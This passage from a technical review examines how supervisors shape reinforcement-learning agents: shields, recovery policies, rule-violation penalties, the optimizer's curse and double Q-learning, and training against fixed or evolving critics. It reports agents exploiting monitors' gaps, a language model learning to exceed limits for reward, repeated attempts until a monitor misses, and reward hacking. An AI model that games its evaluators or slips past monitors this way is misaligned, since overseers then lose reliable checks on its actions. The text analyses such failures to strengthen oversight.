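Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, provide part of the missing theory. They consider a recovery policy that takes over whenever a robot leaves a fixed safe region. The probability of a whole run is a product of the environment's transition probabilities, the agent's action probabilities inside the region and the recovery policy's outside it. Only the agent's probabilities depend on the parameters θ being trained (a different θ from the one above). The gradient of the expected return is therefore

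E[ Σ 1(s_t is in the safe region) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) × r ],

where r is the return of the whole run and the indicator 1(…) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Steps controlled by the recovery policy drop out of the sum, although their consequences still count in r.

This gradient raises the return that the agent and the recovery policy earn together. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, it is a form of direct reward maximisation, so it can create an incentive to steer towards or away from states that trigger recovery. It creates no incentive to make the policy look acceptable, because the trigger depends only on the robot's state.

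Many monitors, such as the classifier that checks tool calls in Claude Code, judge the proposed action instead. If developers used such a monitor during training, they could record the agent's proposal and treat the block as the environment's response. Following the ordinary policy gradient would then also optimize for reward with the monitor in place. But developers can't tell from the gradient's direction whether a large network will end up learning the rule behind the vetoes, a narrow habit of avoiding the blocked actions, or a way past the monitor. Practical algorithms also use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

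### Whether the agent learns the restraint itself

If the supervisor might be absent one day, the agent must learn to avoid the danger by itself. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first while avoiding collisions. At each junction, a shield calculated the probability that each corridor would lead to a collision within a limited number of steps, and blocked the corridors that were too risky.

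An uninformed shield only blocks actions, so the agent never finds out why they are bad. An informed shield also gives the agent a penalty, here −100, for every blocked action in the current state. After training, the researchers ran each policy for 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one. For an agent rewarded for cutting off its opponent, the results were:

| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
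|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Uninformed | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, permissive | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in place, all four agents did about equally well. When it was removed, the agent that had trained without a shield did best and the one that had trained with the uninformed shield did worst. Wins also depend on skill, but separate collision counts showed that the agent trained without a shield had learned to avoid collisions better than the others.

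These agents used a form of Q-learning and received a 100-point penalty for losing a game. In theory, the shield should not affect what Q-learning agents learn, so they should still discover that collisions are bad. But the shield stopped them from trying the actions they would have learned this from.

The penalties helped, but they didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from than crashes, because an informed shield penalises actions that might lead to a collision several moves later. They conclude that a shield used in training should stay in place afterwards. The unshielded agent chose better actions because it had learned from actual collisions, which designers usually want to avoid outside a game.

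### Learning from recovery steps

Unlike an uninformed shield, a recovery policy gives the agent a demonstration of what to do instead. Daneshmand and colleagues compared several ways of using these demonstrations on simulated walking robots, all with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. One approach, taken from Recovery RL, records the agent's proposed action during recovery as if it had been executed. Another does the same but adds a penalty of 1 per recovery step.

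SafeExplorer leaves recovery steps out of the policy update, as the formula requires, and calculates the critic's targets for those steps directly. It also trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only where the recovery succeeded. The contrast was greatest on the four-legged Ant robot, whose recovery policy failed in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of attempts:

| Treatment of recovery steps | Falls in training | Reward in training | Reward with recovery switched off |
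|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 37,600 | 259 | 299 |
| Record the proposed action | 51,987 | 76 | 83 |
| Record the proposed action and add a penalty | 55,202 | 70 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 | 2,698 | 3,124 |

The last column shows that the SafeExplorer agent had learned to stay upright without help. The filtered imitation seems to be responsible. SafeExplorer reached the researchers' success threshold in all ten training runs, but versions without the filter reached it in at most two. Removing recovery steps from the update did not make the agent able to cope alone, because it did not directly teach the agent what to do outside the safe region.

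The comparison is a little unfair to Recovery RL, whose original algorithm learns the values of proposed actions, so recording them makes sense there. Daneshmand and colleagues transferred only the recording rule to PPO, where they say it biases the update. The theory doesn't fully support this explanation. If the recovery policy takes over regardless of what the agent proposes, the proposal doesn't affect the return and its contribution to the exact gradient averages to zero, so recording it should add noise rather than bias.

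SafeExplorer's advantage is also smaller once falls during the recovery policy's training are included. Training that policy for the Ant caused 17,723 falls. Counting these, SafeExplorer halved the number of falls compared with ordinary PPO, instead of cutting it by a factor of 43. Not every robot learned to do without the recovery policy. A simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, still needed it on about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training.

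### Penalties without a veto

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), the supervisor only changes the reward and does not block any actions. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks where breaking a stated rule increases the agent's reward. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an external service. Its tools let it exceed the limit, and doing so earns more reward than any strategy that obeys the limit.

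One version of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point whenever a run contained a violation. In theory, the penalty makes obedience the best strategy if it is larger than the gap between the best reward with a violation and the best reward without one. Shen then tested the models on the same jobs with a restricted and an expanded allowance, using 48 attempts for each:

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
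|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Runs with a violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs where a violation paid, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Share of work done, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of work done, expanded | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model more productive and much less obedient. The penalty restored its obedience, and the few remaining violations earned no more than obeying could have. The improvement over the starting model is less certain, because it amounts to nine more safe completions out of 48.

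When the allowance was larger, the model used the extra requests within the rules in 93.8 per cent of attempts, so it had not simply learned to make fewer requests. Some of the restraint carried over to different rules. On 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed during the work, a model trained with the penalty on resource tasks completed 89.1 per cent of attempts safely, compared with 53.1 per cent for one trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules removed only part of the problem.

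Unlike the shielded snakes, this model could take forbidden actions and experience the consequences, which was acceptable because the tasks were simulated. The penalty came from exact checks, built into each environment, that the model could not alter. A learned monitor would miss some violations, and those would still earn the higher reward.

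## Why a separate evaluator can correct over-optimistic value estimates

A monitor can supply information that the agent's rewards leave out, such as a person's judgement of which harms are unacceptable. It may also help when the rewards are right. An agent that picks the action with the highest value estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, and a second evaluator with different errors can reveal the overestimate.

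### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions whose true values are all 0. Its estimates are unbiased (right on average), but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 1.54, even though the action's true value is 0.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed how it misleads businesses that choose the project with the highest estimated value. The gap between the highest estimate and that option's true value grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. With errors like those above, the gap averages 0.56 for two options and 0.85 for three. For thirty it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary for general readers.

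The proof is short, as Ben-Haim shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Let Vᵢ be the estimate for action i and μᵢ its true value. Call the action with the highest estimate k and the truly best action m. The agent chose k because V_k is at least as high as V_m, and V_m averages μ_m because the estimates are unbiased. So V_k averages at least μ_m, which is at least as high as μ_k. In general,

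E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ],

or in words, the expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation.

The effect is largest when the actions are equally good, because errors alone then decide which one the agent picks. Smith and Winkler also considered three actions worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors with a standard deviation of 1. At Δ = 1, the agent picks the best action 73 per cent of the time, but its estimate for the chosen action is still 0.54 too high on average. At Δ = 3, it picks the best action 98 per cent of the time, and the average overestimate is only 0.07. These overestimates come from their 2007 correction, as the original paper printed the wrong figures (0.22 for Δ = 1).

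Choosing the action with the highest estimated value does not cause overestimation if the error is the same for every action. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the higher estimate is right on average, because the error does not affect which action is chosen.

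Now a second evaluator scores the action that the agent picked from the original ten. Its errors are as large as the agent's but independent of them. Because these errors didn't influence the choice, its score for the chosen action averages 0, the true value. The second evaluator can therefore remove the bias without being more accurate than the agent.

An agent affected by the curse may still have made the best choice possible on the available information and only overestimated its value, as Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. If ten actions are equally good, no other choice would have been better. The inflated estimate causes trouble when the agent compares it with something else or learns from it.

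### How the error spreads between states

Q-learning learns from over-optimistic value estimates because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. Researchers call this way of learning one estimate from another bootstrapping.

Suppose every reward in a chain of states is 0, and each state has ten actions that all lead to the next state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate in the last state averages 1.54. The estimates in the state before it therefore average 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 instead of 0, and the highest of them averages 1.39 + 1.54 = 2.93. One state further back, the highest estimate averages 4.17. In a long chain, this average approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4, ten times the overestimate from a single choice.

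Gelman describes the same difficulty in decision trees, which alternate between choices and chance events. Valuing a tree means taking the maximum over the options at each choice and the average over the outcomes at each chance event, and estimates that look reasonable at each branch produce an inflated value for the whole tree.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette as an example. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. After each bet it faces the same choice again. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning estimated each bet's value at more than $22, or more than $9 with a learning rate that declined more slowly. The estimates would eventually become correct in a problem this small, but an agent that followed them in the meantime would keep betting when it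 should walk away.

Errors in value estimates can come from sources other than random rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that when all m actions in a state are equally good and the errors sum to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. With ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3. The result doesn't require the errors to be random or independent.

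Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate the overestimation problem by fitting a curve for each of ten actions to exact values at a few states. All ten actions had the same true values, but each curve was fitted to a different set of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible curve matched the sampled states perfectly but made larger errors between them, which increased the overestimates. Neural networks are also flexible, so they can have the same problem. They also found that in Atari games DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, sometimes greatly overestimated the value of its own policy. In two extreme cases, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

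Overestimation can make the policy worse because errors differ between states, so bootstrapping passes on false information about which states are worth reaching. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would stay the same, and so would the policy. Some agents are deliberately optimistic about actions they have rarely tried, which encourages them to explore. But overestimation from taking the maximum can persist even for actions the agent has tried many thousands of times, as in roulette.

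### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another. He calls this a double estimator. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and after each step picks one at random to update. If it picks Q_A, it finds the action a\* with the highest Q_A estimate in the next state s′, then makes the update

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s, a)],

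where α is the learning rate. When it updates Q_B, the tables swap roles. Each table learns from different steps, but the agent can use both when it decides how to act.

To see why this does not overestimate, assume that Q_B is unbiased and that its errors are independent of Q_A's. Let Q(s′, a) be the true value of action a. Since Q_B's errors did not affect the choice of a\*, its estimate for a\* averages the true value of whichever action Q_A selects:

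E[Q_B(s′, a\*)] = Σ P(a\* = a) Q(s′, a) ≤ max Q(s′, a).

The sum is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The assumption that the two tables' errors are independent is not quite true in practice because each table learns from the other's estimates, even though they learn from separate steps.

The same formula shows why double Q-learning can underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and all estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Q_A rates the worse action higher about 24 per cent of the time, so Q_B's estimate for the selected action averages 0.76, although the best action is worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning uses the higher of its two estimates, which averages 1.20.

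The estimate of 0.76 is too low for the value of the best action, which Q-learning needs for its update, but it is exactly right as the average value of the actions that Q_A selects. A monitor usually has to judge the action that the agent proposes, not the best one available, so this underestimation is a defect in a monitor only if its scores also train the agent.

Underestimation can slow learning considerably. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it receives 1 at every step forever. Always staying in the first state is worth 110, and moving is worth 100. If the agent's current estimate for the first state is only a little above 100, staying and moving look almost equally good.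 Errors of up to 1 in the estimates then often lead double Q-learning to select the wrong action, which keeps the estimate low.

Ren and colleagues found two values besides the correct 110, about 100.2 and 101.2, that the update leaves unchanged on average. Each is the true value of a policy that sometimes makes the wrong choice. The researchers compare these values to points where an optimiser can get stuck for a while but eventually escape, so learning may stall there temporarily.

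In van Hasselt's experiments, the benefits outweighed this problem. In roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than ordinary Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, it earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, even though its estimate for the starting state was hardly any closer to the truth after 10,000 steps.

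Other methods let designers adjust the bias. The actor-critic algorithm TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then chooses the highest of these, and adding more estimates makes the result more cautious. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) provides a setting that adjusts the bias continuously. In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) average all the action estimates that are not significantly below the highest, and control the bias through the significance level. They cite older statistical results showing that, for many distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists, so a designer usually has to decide which direction of error is less harmful.

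### Deep Double Q-learning

Double DQN, the algorithm behind the Space Invaders agent in the HIRL experiments, applies only part of van Hasselt's idea. It chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the target network. The target network is an older, periodically refreshed copy of the current network, so it repeats many of the same errors.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two estimators that learn from each other, as in the original Double Q-learning. They compared the result with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less in 42 games and performed better in 47.

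They also varied how much the two estimators had in common. The scores below are averages relative to human performance that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results:

| Version | What the estimators share | Score compared with Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with two outputs (the main version) | All hidden layers | 31% higher | Usually overestimates |
| Separate upper layers | The image-processing layers | 32% higher | Lower, often an underestimate |
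| Separate networks | Only the stored experience | 23% higher | Lowest, often an underestimate |

Estimators that shared less overestimated less. In another test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each estimator its own store of experience, which reduced overestimation again for both the main version and the separate networks. But the main version then played slightly worse, and the separate networks played much worse.

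Deep Double Q-learning updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the growth of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by doubling Deep Double Q-learning's update rate. The algorithm still overestimated values less than Double DQN, but it played worse than at the original rate.

These results support the theory that shared parameters and data sustain overestimation. They also show that independence makes learning harder, because two networks that share nothing must each learn to interpret the screen from less data. A monitor built from scratch has a similar disadvantage, since it cannot use what the agent has learned.

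### Four premises behind an outside evaluator

Double Q-learning is a method for training an agent, and neither of its estimators is external in the sense used for supervisors, because both learn from the agent's rewards. But the reasoning behind it can also support giving an outside evaluator a say over the agent's actions. The argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluator's errors are independent of the agent's.
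2. The evaluator took no part in selecting the action.
3. The evaluator and the agent estimate the same quantity.
4. The evaluator's verdict changes what happens next.

**Independent errors.** Two evaluators trained on the same data do not meet the requirement of independent errors, even if they are separate networks with different designs. If the data happen to make one action look good, both will overrate it. In the ten-action example, if the agent's and evaluator's errors for the same action have correlation ρ, the evaluator's score for the action the agent rates highest averages 1.54ρ. If half the variance of each error comes from shared data and the rest is independent, ρ is 0.5, and the evaluator removes only half the bias, still overestimating that action by 0.77 on average.

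A monitor trained on human labels is more likely to be independent of the agent than a second critic trained on the agent's rewards. Independence is less likely in unfamiliar situations, where both networks may be misled by the same superficial resemblance to their training data. SMARLA's monitor is not independent in this sense, because it uses only the agent's Q-values.

The evaluator's errors no longer cancel out if its scores help select the action. Suppose the system averages the agent's and the evaluator's scores for each of the ten actions and picks the action with the highest average. The combined score is more accurate than either alone, but the chosen action's combined score is still 1.09 too high on average, and so is the evaluator's own score for it, because the evaluator's errors now affect which action is chosen.

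A veto also selects actions by their scores, so the monitor tends to overestimate the actions it passes. Suppose that the agent's actions are all worth 0 and that the monitor's scores have standard normal errors. The monitor passes only actions it scores above 1, and the agent must choose again after a block. About one action in six passes, and the monitor overestimates the passed actions by 1.53 on average. This optimizer's curse is almost exactly as large as the agent's was. Conservative safety critics overestimate risk partly to offset this effect.

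*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a test set gives an unbiased estimate of a chosen model's accuracy only if developers did not use that set to choose the model. Similarly, a monitor's scores for the actions it has approved are poor evidence of how good those actions are. Judging the actions requires separate evidence, such as their outcomes.

The optimizer's curse is a reason to use a separate evaluator only if the evaluator and the agent estimate the same quantity. The agent estimates future reward, while HIRL's blocker estimates whether a person would block the action. In Road Runner, the agent could be right that losing a life would earn more points even if the blocker is also right that a person would forbid it. The blocker would then be enforcing a different standard instead of correcting an over-optimistic estimate. The designer may well want that,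 but the optimizer's curse does not justify it.

Two estimates of future reward can differ because only one assumes that a recovery policy will take over. A designer who mistook this difference for an estimation error would make an unwarranted correction.

When ten actions are equally good, the agent can choose better with a corrected value estimate only if it also has an option outside that set, such as walking away from the roulette table or using a fallback action.

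Suppose a fallback is known to be worth 0.5, and the agent takes its highest-rated action whenever it estimates that action's value above 0.5. If all ten actions are really worth 0, the agent wrongly passes up the fallback 97.5 per cent of the time, and gets 0.5 less than the fallback each time. If an independent evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 must also score the action above 0.5, the agent makes this mistake only about 30 per cent of the time. However, if the proposed action were really worth 1, the evaluator would wrongly reject it 31 per cent of the time. If the evaluator's score were only logged, it would have no effect on which actions the agent takes.

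### Combining the agent's estimate with the monitor's

The independent evaluator in the last example gives an unbiased score, but a single score is noisy. A system can get a more accurate estimate by combining that score with the agent's estimate and with what designers know about actions in general.

Suppose that the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's errors and the monitor's errors follow the same distribution, and the true values and both sets of errors are independent. If the agent estimates an action's value at 3, the action's expected true value is only 1.5. True values and the agent's errors vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of a high estimate.

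If the monitor scores the same action at 0, the expected value falls to 1. The three sources of information have equal variance and so get equal weight:

(0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1,

where the first 0 is the average for all actions, 3 is the agent's estimate and the last 0 is the monitor's score. The monitor's score does not replace the agent's, because the monitor may be wrong too. A monitor score of 1.5 would leave the expected value at 1.5, since that is the score to expect after the agent's estimate. A score of 3 would raise it to 2.

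Agreement between the monitor and the agent's critic is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 and both gave a score of 3, the expected value would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.7. If the monitor were an exact copy of the critic, it would also give a score of 3, but the expected value would stay at 1.5.

The first step, from 3 to 1.5, needed no monitor. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior distribution describing how true values vary before anyone has evaluated the particular option. The adjustment removes the optimizer's curse on average. It can also change which option is chosen, because less reliable estimates shrink more. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation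 of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second option is chosen.

However, someone has to supply the distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where they would come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the adjustment is guaranteed to remove the bias only if the prior is right. If the designer wrongly believes that true values have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, an estimate of 3 shrinks only to 2.7, and most of the over-optimism remains. An independent monitor's score is unbiased without a prior, which helps when an agent faces tasks unlike any its designers have seen.

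A monitor also provides new information about the particular action. With the right prior but no monitor, the system treats all actions with an estimate of 3 alike, although some are much better than others. The monitor helps distinguish them, reducing the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.58. This improvement is modest, as expected from a monitor no more accurate than the agent.

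### Independence and fixedness

An evaluator can correct the agent's value estimates even if it changes while the agent learns. In Double Q-learning, both tables change throughout training, yet each corrects the other's selection errors. Freezing an evaluator is also not enough to make it correct the agent. If a developer freezes a copy of the agent's critic and uses it to check the agent's next choice, the copy gives the same score that led to the choice, which is 1.54 for the winning action in the ten-action example.

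The target network in Double DQN falls between these cases. It stays fixed for thousands of updates at a time, which makes learning more stable, but it corrects the agent only to the extent that the agent's network has changed since the last copy. Nagarajan and colleagues' two estimators correct more because they learn partly different things, not because either stays fixed longer.

Keeping the evaluator fixed also prevents the agent's learning from altering it, so an update that makes the agent over-optimistic can't make the evaluator over-optimistic too. Retraining the evaluator on new labels preserves this protection as long as the labels don't come from the agent.

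But even a fixed evaluator can lose its independence from the agent. Suppose their errors are uncorrelated at first, so ρ is 0. If the agent then trains on rewards that depend on the evaluator's verdicts, it learns to value the actions that the evaluator overrates. This raises ρ, which increases the evaluator's average overestimate of the chosen action, 1.54ρ. Agents have exploited frozen critics in this way.

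### Errors that both evaluators share

When an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated, even if its errors are random. A separate evaluator with independent errors removes this bias because its errors did not influence the choice. Systematic errors remain, however many evaluators of the same kind score the action.

Suppose a robot's reward function leaves out the damage the robot does to the floor. The agent's critic won't account for that damage, and neither will a second critic trained on the same rewards, even with separate parameters and separate experience. Double Q-learning could make both critics' predictions of reward perfectly accurate, but those predictions would still exclude the damage. A monitor trained on human labels might detect it, but only if the people labelling the actions could see the floor.

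Adding more evaluators of the same kind does not reduce the overestimate. In the example where half the variance comes from shared data, one additional evaluator overestimates the winner by 0.77 on average, and so does the mean score of a hundred such evaluators. Averaging cancels most of their independent errors, which makes the score steadier, but it does not remove the error they share. Close agreement among them could therefore give a designer false confidence.

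Reducing a shared error requires evidence from a different source. For the robot, this could be an inspection of the floor after each run, or labels from people who can see a camera view that the first group did not have.

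## What happens when the agent is optimised against a fixed evaluator

Training an agent to score highly on an evaluator can destroy the independence that makes the evaluator useful. How quickly this happens depends on whether the designer uses the evaluator to check the agent or to train it.

### Check and target

Suppose a model rates a cleaning robot's work from a photograph of the floor. If the rating is used only to check the work, not to train the robot, the model may miss a scratch that lies in shadow, but the robot doesn't learn to put scratches there. If the robot is trained to maximise the rating, training reinforces whatever raises it. Covering a scratch with a rug gets the same rating as repairing it and takes less work, so training favours covering it.

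Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent whose main aim is a high grade. Such an agent searches for plans that the grader overrates, and the more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one. It can do this without tampering with the grader. These researchers doubt that a better grader would help, since even a grader for a simple goal will misjudge some plans when there are so many possible ones. They also doubt that the grader can keep up by becoming more capable along with the agent. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the agent knows how the grader works and has designed the plan to mislead it.

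Their alternative is an agent that aims at a clean floor instead of a high rating. If this agent suspects that a plan looks good only because of an error in its own judgement, it has a reason to drop the plan, whereas an agent that aims at the rating has a reason to carry it out.

Critics of this argument reply that the alternative has a similar weakness. The robot would get its aim from training, and if its trainers sometimes rewarded a hidden scratch by mistake, it might learn to aim for floors that look clean. It would then lay rugs too. The designer has to choose between errors in the grader and errors in the aim, and the argument doesn't show which are worse. Critics add that a grader only has to be right about the plans this agent can find, not about every conceivable plan.

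The replies are good reasons not to rule out graders altogether. But even according to them, a grader that is safe with one agent may be unsafe with a more capable one. The dispute is also about what an agent aims at. A policy can exploit an evaluator without having any aims, as long as training keeps the changes that raise the score.

### Repeated attempts against a check

A monitor also gives less protection if the agent can keep trying. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of dangerous actions and the agent proposes 500 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the monitor could miss only about one dangerous action in 50,000.

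Attempts are rarely independent, because a monitor tends to give similar actions the same verdict. Suppose the 500 attempts fall into groups, and the monitor either catches or misses a whole group:

| Different kinds of attempt | Attempts of each kind | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 10 | 39.5% |
| 500 | 1 | 99.3% |

On average, five actions pass in every row. Correlation makes a failure less likely but larger, and in the first row either all 500 attempts pass or none do. Correlation helps if a single action, such as deleting a database, does all the damage, but it doesn't reduce the average damage if every action does a little.

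These figures assume that the agent doesn't respond to the monitor's verdicts. Suppose instead that the agent tries kinds of action at random until one passes, and then repeats it. If the monitor misses one kind in a hundred, about 400 of the 500 attempts pass on average, instead of five. The Road Runner agent similarly settled on the one way of dying that its blocker missed.

Each blocked attempt is evidence that something is wrong. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and a person halts the agent after its third blocked attempt, the chance that a dangerous action has already passed is about 3 per cent. A limit on attempts can therefore reduce the risk more than a large improvement in the monitor. But false alarms also count towards the limit. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of safe actions would halt a harmless agent about once every 300 actions. That may be acceptable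 once the agent is in use, but training can involve millions of actions, which would mean thousands of halts.

### A frozen critic on Game24

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small language model on Game24, a puzzle where the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. A program checks the answers exactly. The model starts with random noise and refines the whole answer over 64 steps, rather than writing it from left to right, and turns it into text only at the end.

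The program can check only finished text, so the researchers trained a critic to predict from a half-refined answer whether the program would accept it. Training then optimised the model against the critic by changing the model in whatever direction raised the critic's prediction most steeply.

The critic was accurate to begin with. On the original model's answers, its predictions correlated with the true results at 0.93. When it ranked several attempts at the same puzzle, the attempt it ranked first was correct 94 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a random pick.

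In one run, the researchers kept this critic frozen. They measured its score in log-odds, where 0 means a predicted even chance of success, 3 means about a 95 per cent chance, and 80 means a chance of failure below one in 10³⁴. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the average score on the training puzzles rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share the model solved fell from 78 per cent to 0. On puzzles the model had not seen, accuracy started at 44 per cent, peaked at 49.3 per cent and ended at 0.5 per cent.

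The critic's score improved steadily, and only the exact checker revealed the collapse. The critic already seems to have overestimated success at iteration 250, when its score implied a rate of about 95 per cent and the true figure was 78 per cent.

An otherwise identical run avoided the collapse because the researchers kept refitting the critic. After each change to the model, it attempted 32 fresh puzzles, the program marked them, and the researchers adjusted the critic's final layers to fit recent results. Every ten iterations they tested whether the critic could still tell right answers from wrong ones, and trained it further if it could not. Accuracy on unseen puzzles peaked at 58.2 per cent and ended at 57.5 per cent. Retraining the whole critic also prevented the collapse, but accuracy ended at only 49.3 per cent.

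Han and colleagues report that training the frozen critic on more data beforehand made no difference, and the model still exploited the critic within a few hundred updates. As with HIRL's blocker, high average accuracy offered little protection.

A frozen critic can still be useful for small changes to the model. In a separate test, the researchers moved the original model one step in the direction the critic favoured. Accuracy rose by about 4 points when the step was a quarter or half of the distance the model travels in a full training run, but it did not rise when the step covered the full distance. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with other targets, the full-length step still helped, so a designer can't know how large a step is useful without measuring true results.

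Two features of this experiment probably made the failure worse than it would be for most monitors. The training algorithm could calculate exactly how to change an answer to raise the score, whereas the Road Runner agent had to find its blocker's gaps by chance. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so training kept raising the score long after the critic's output was close to certainty. The remedy was also unusually easy, since a program could grade every answer correctly with very little computation.

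### Advice that goes out of date

A fixed evaluator can become less useful even if the agent gains nothing by fooling it. In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the critic is a language model that gives written advice. The agent attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and describes what went wrong, and the agent tries again. The agent's reward comes from the environment's score, so the agent isn't rewarded for the critic's errors.

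The researchers' system, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent and rewards it for the improvement that follows its advice. If s₀ is the score before the advice and s₁ the score after it, the critic's reward is

ln[(1.1 − s₀)/(1.1 − s₁)].

An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth more than five times as much as one from 0.1 to 0.15, which encourages the critic to find the small faults that remain in good attempts.

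They compared ECHO with a version whose critic stayed frozen and with ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic. The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), household chores described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching documents (DeepSearch). They used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Model | No critic | Frozen critic | Evolving critic |
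|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4B | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| WebShop | 7B | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld | 4B | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| SciWorld | 7B | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch | 4B | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| DeepSearch | 7B | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

On WebShop, the agent trained with the frozen critic did well early in training, but it then improved more slowly and ECHO overtook it. By the end, the frozen critic was better than no critic in five of the eight comparisons, though often only slightly. On SciWorld, it lowered both models' scores by 9 points or more.

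Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in the agent's mistakes during training. They collected failed runs from early, middle and late in training, asked another language model to diagnose each one, and mapped the diagnoses by similarity. The most common kinds of failure shifted in all four tasks, although early and late failures partly overlapped in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Advice that suits the crude mistakes of early training may be useless or distracting once only subtle ones remain.

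The comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness. The frozen critic seems to have been an ordinary language model that wasn't trained to give advice on these tasks, so part of ECHO's advantage may come from training the critic at all. Freezing a trained critic halfway through training would separate the two effects.

### Why updating is not a complete answer

A fixed evaluator goes out of date, and an agent can exploit its errors. But if the evaluator keeps learning, the agent influences its training data. The agent's behaviour determines which situations occur, as when the Space Invaders agent stayed away from two of its three barriers. In some environments, the agent can also influence the labels.

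In Game24, the model chose which answers the critic learned from, but it could not change the program's marks. ECHO's critic likewise relied on scores from the environment. Li and colleagues warn that if those scores are biased, the critic and the agent may both learn the bias.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) discusses faulty reward signals. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. If the agent finds a bug that gives a bonus, a reward model that serves as the evaluator and keeps learning from observed rewards will learn to predict the bonus, and will therefore score the hack highly.

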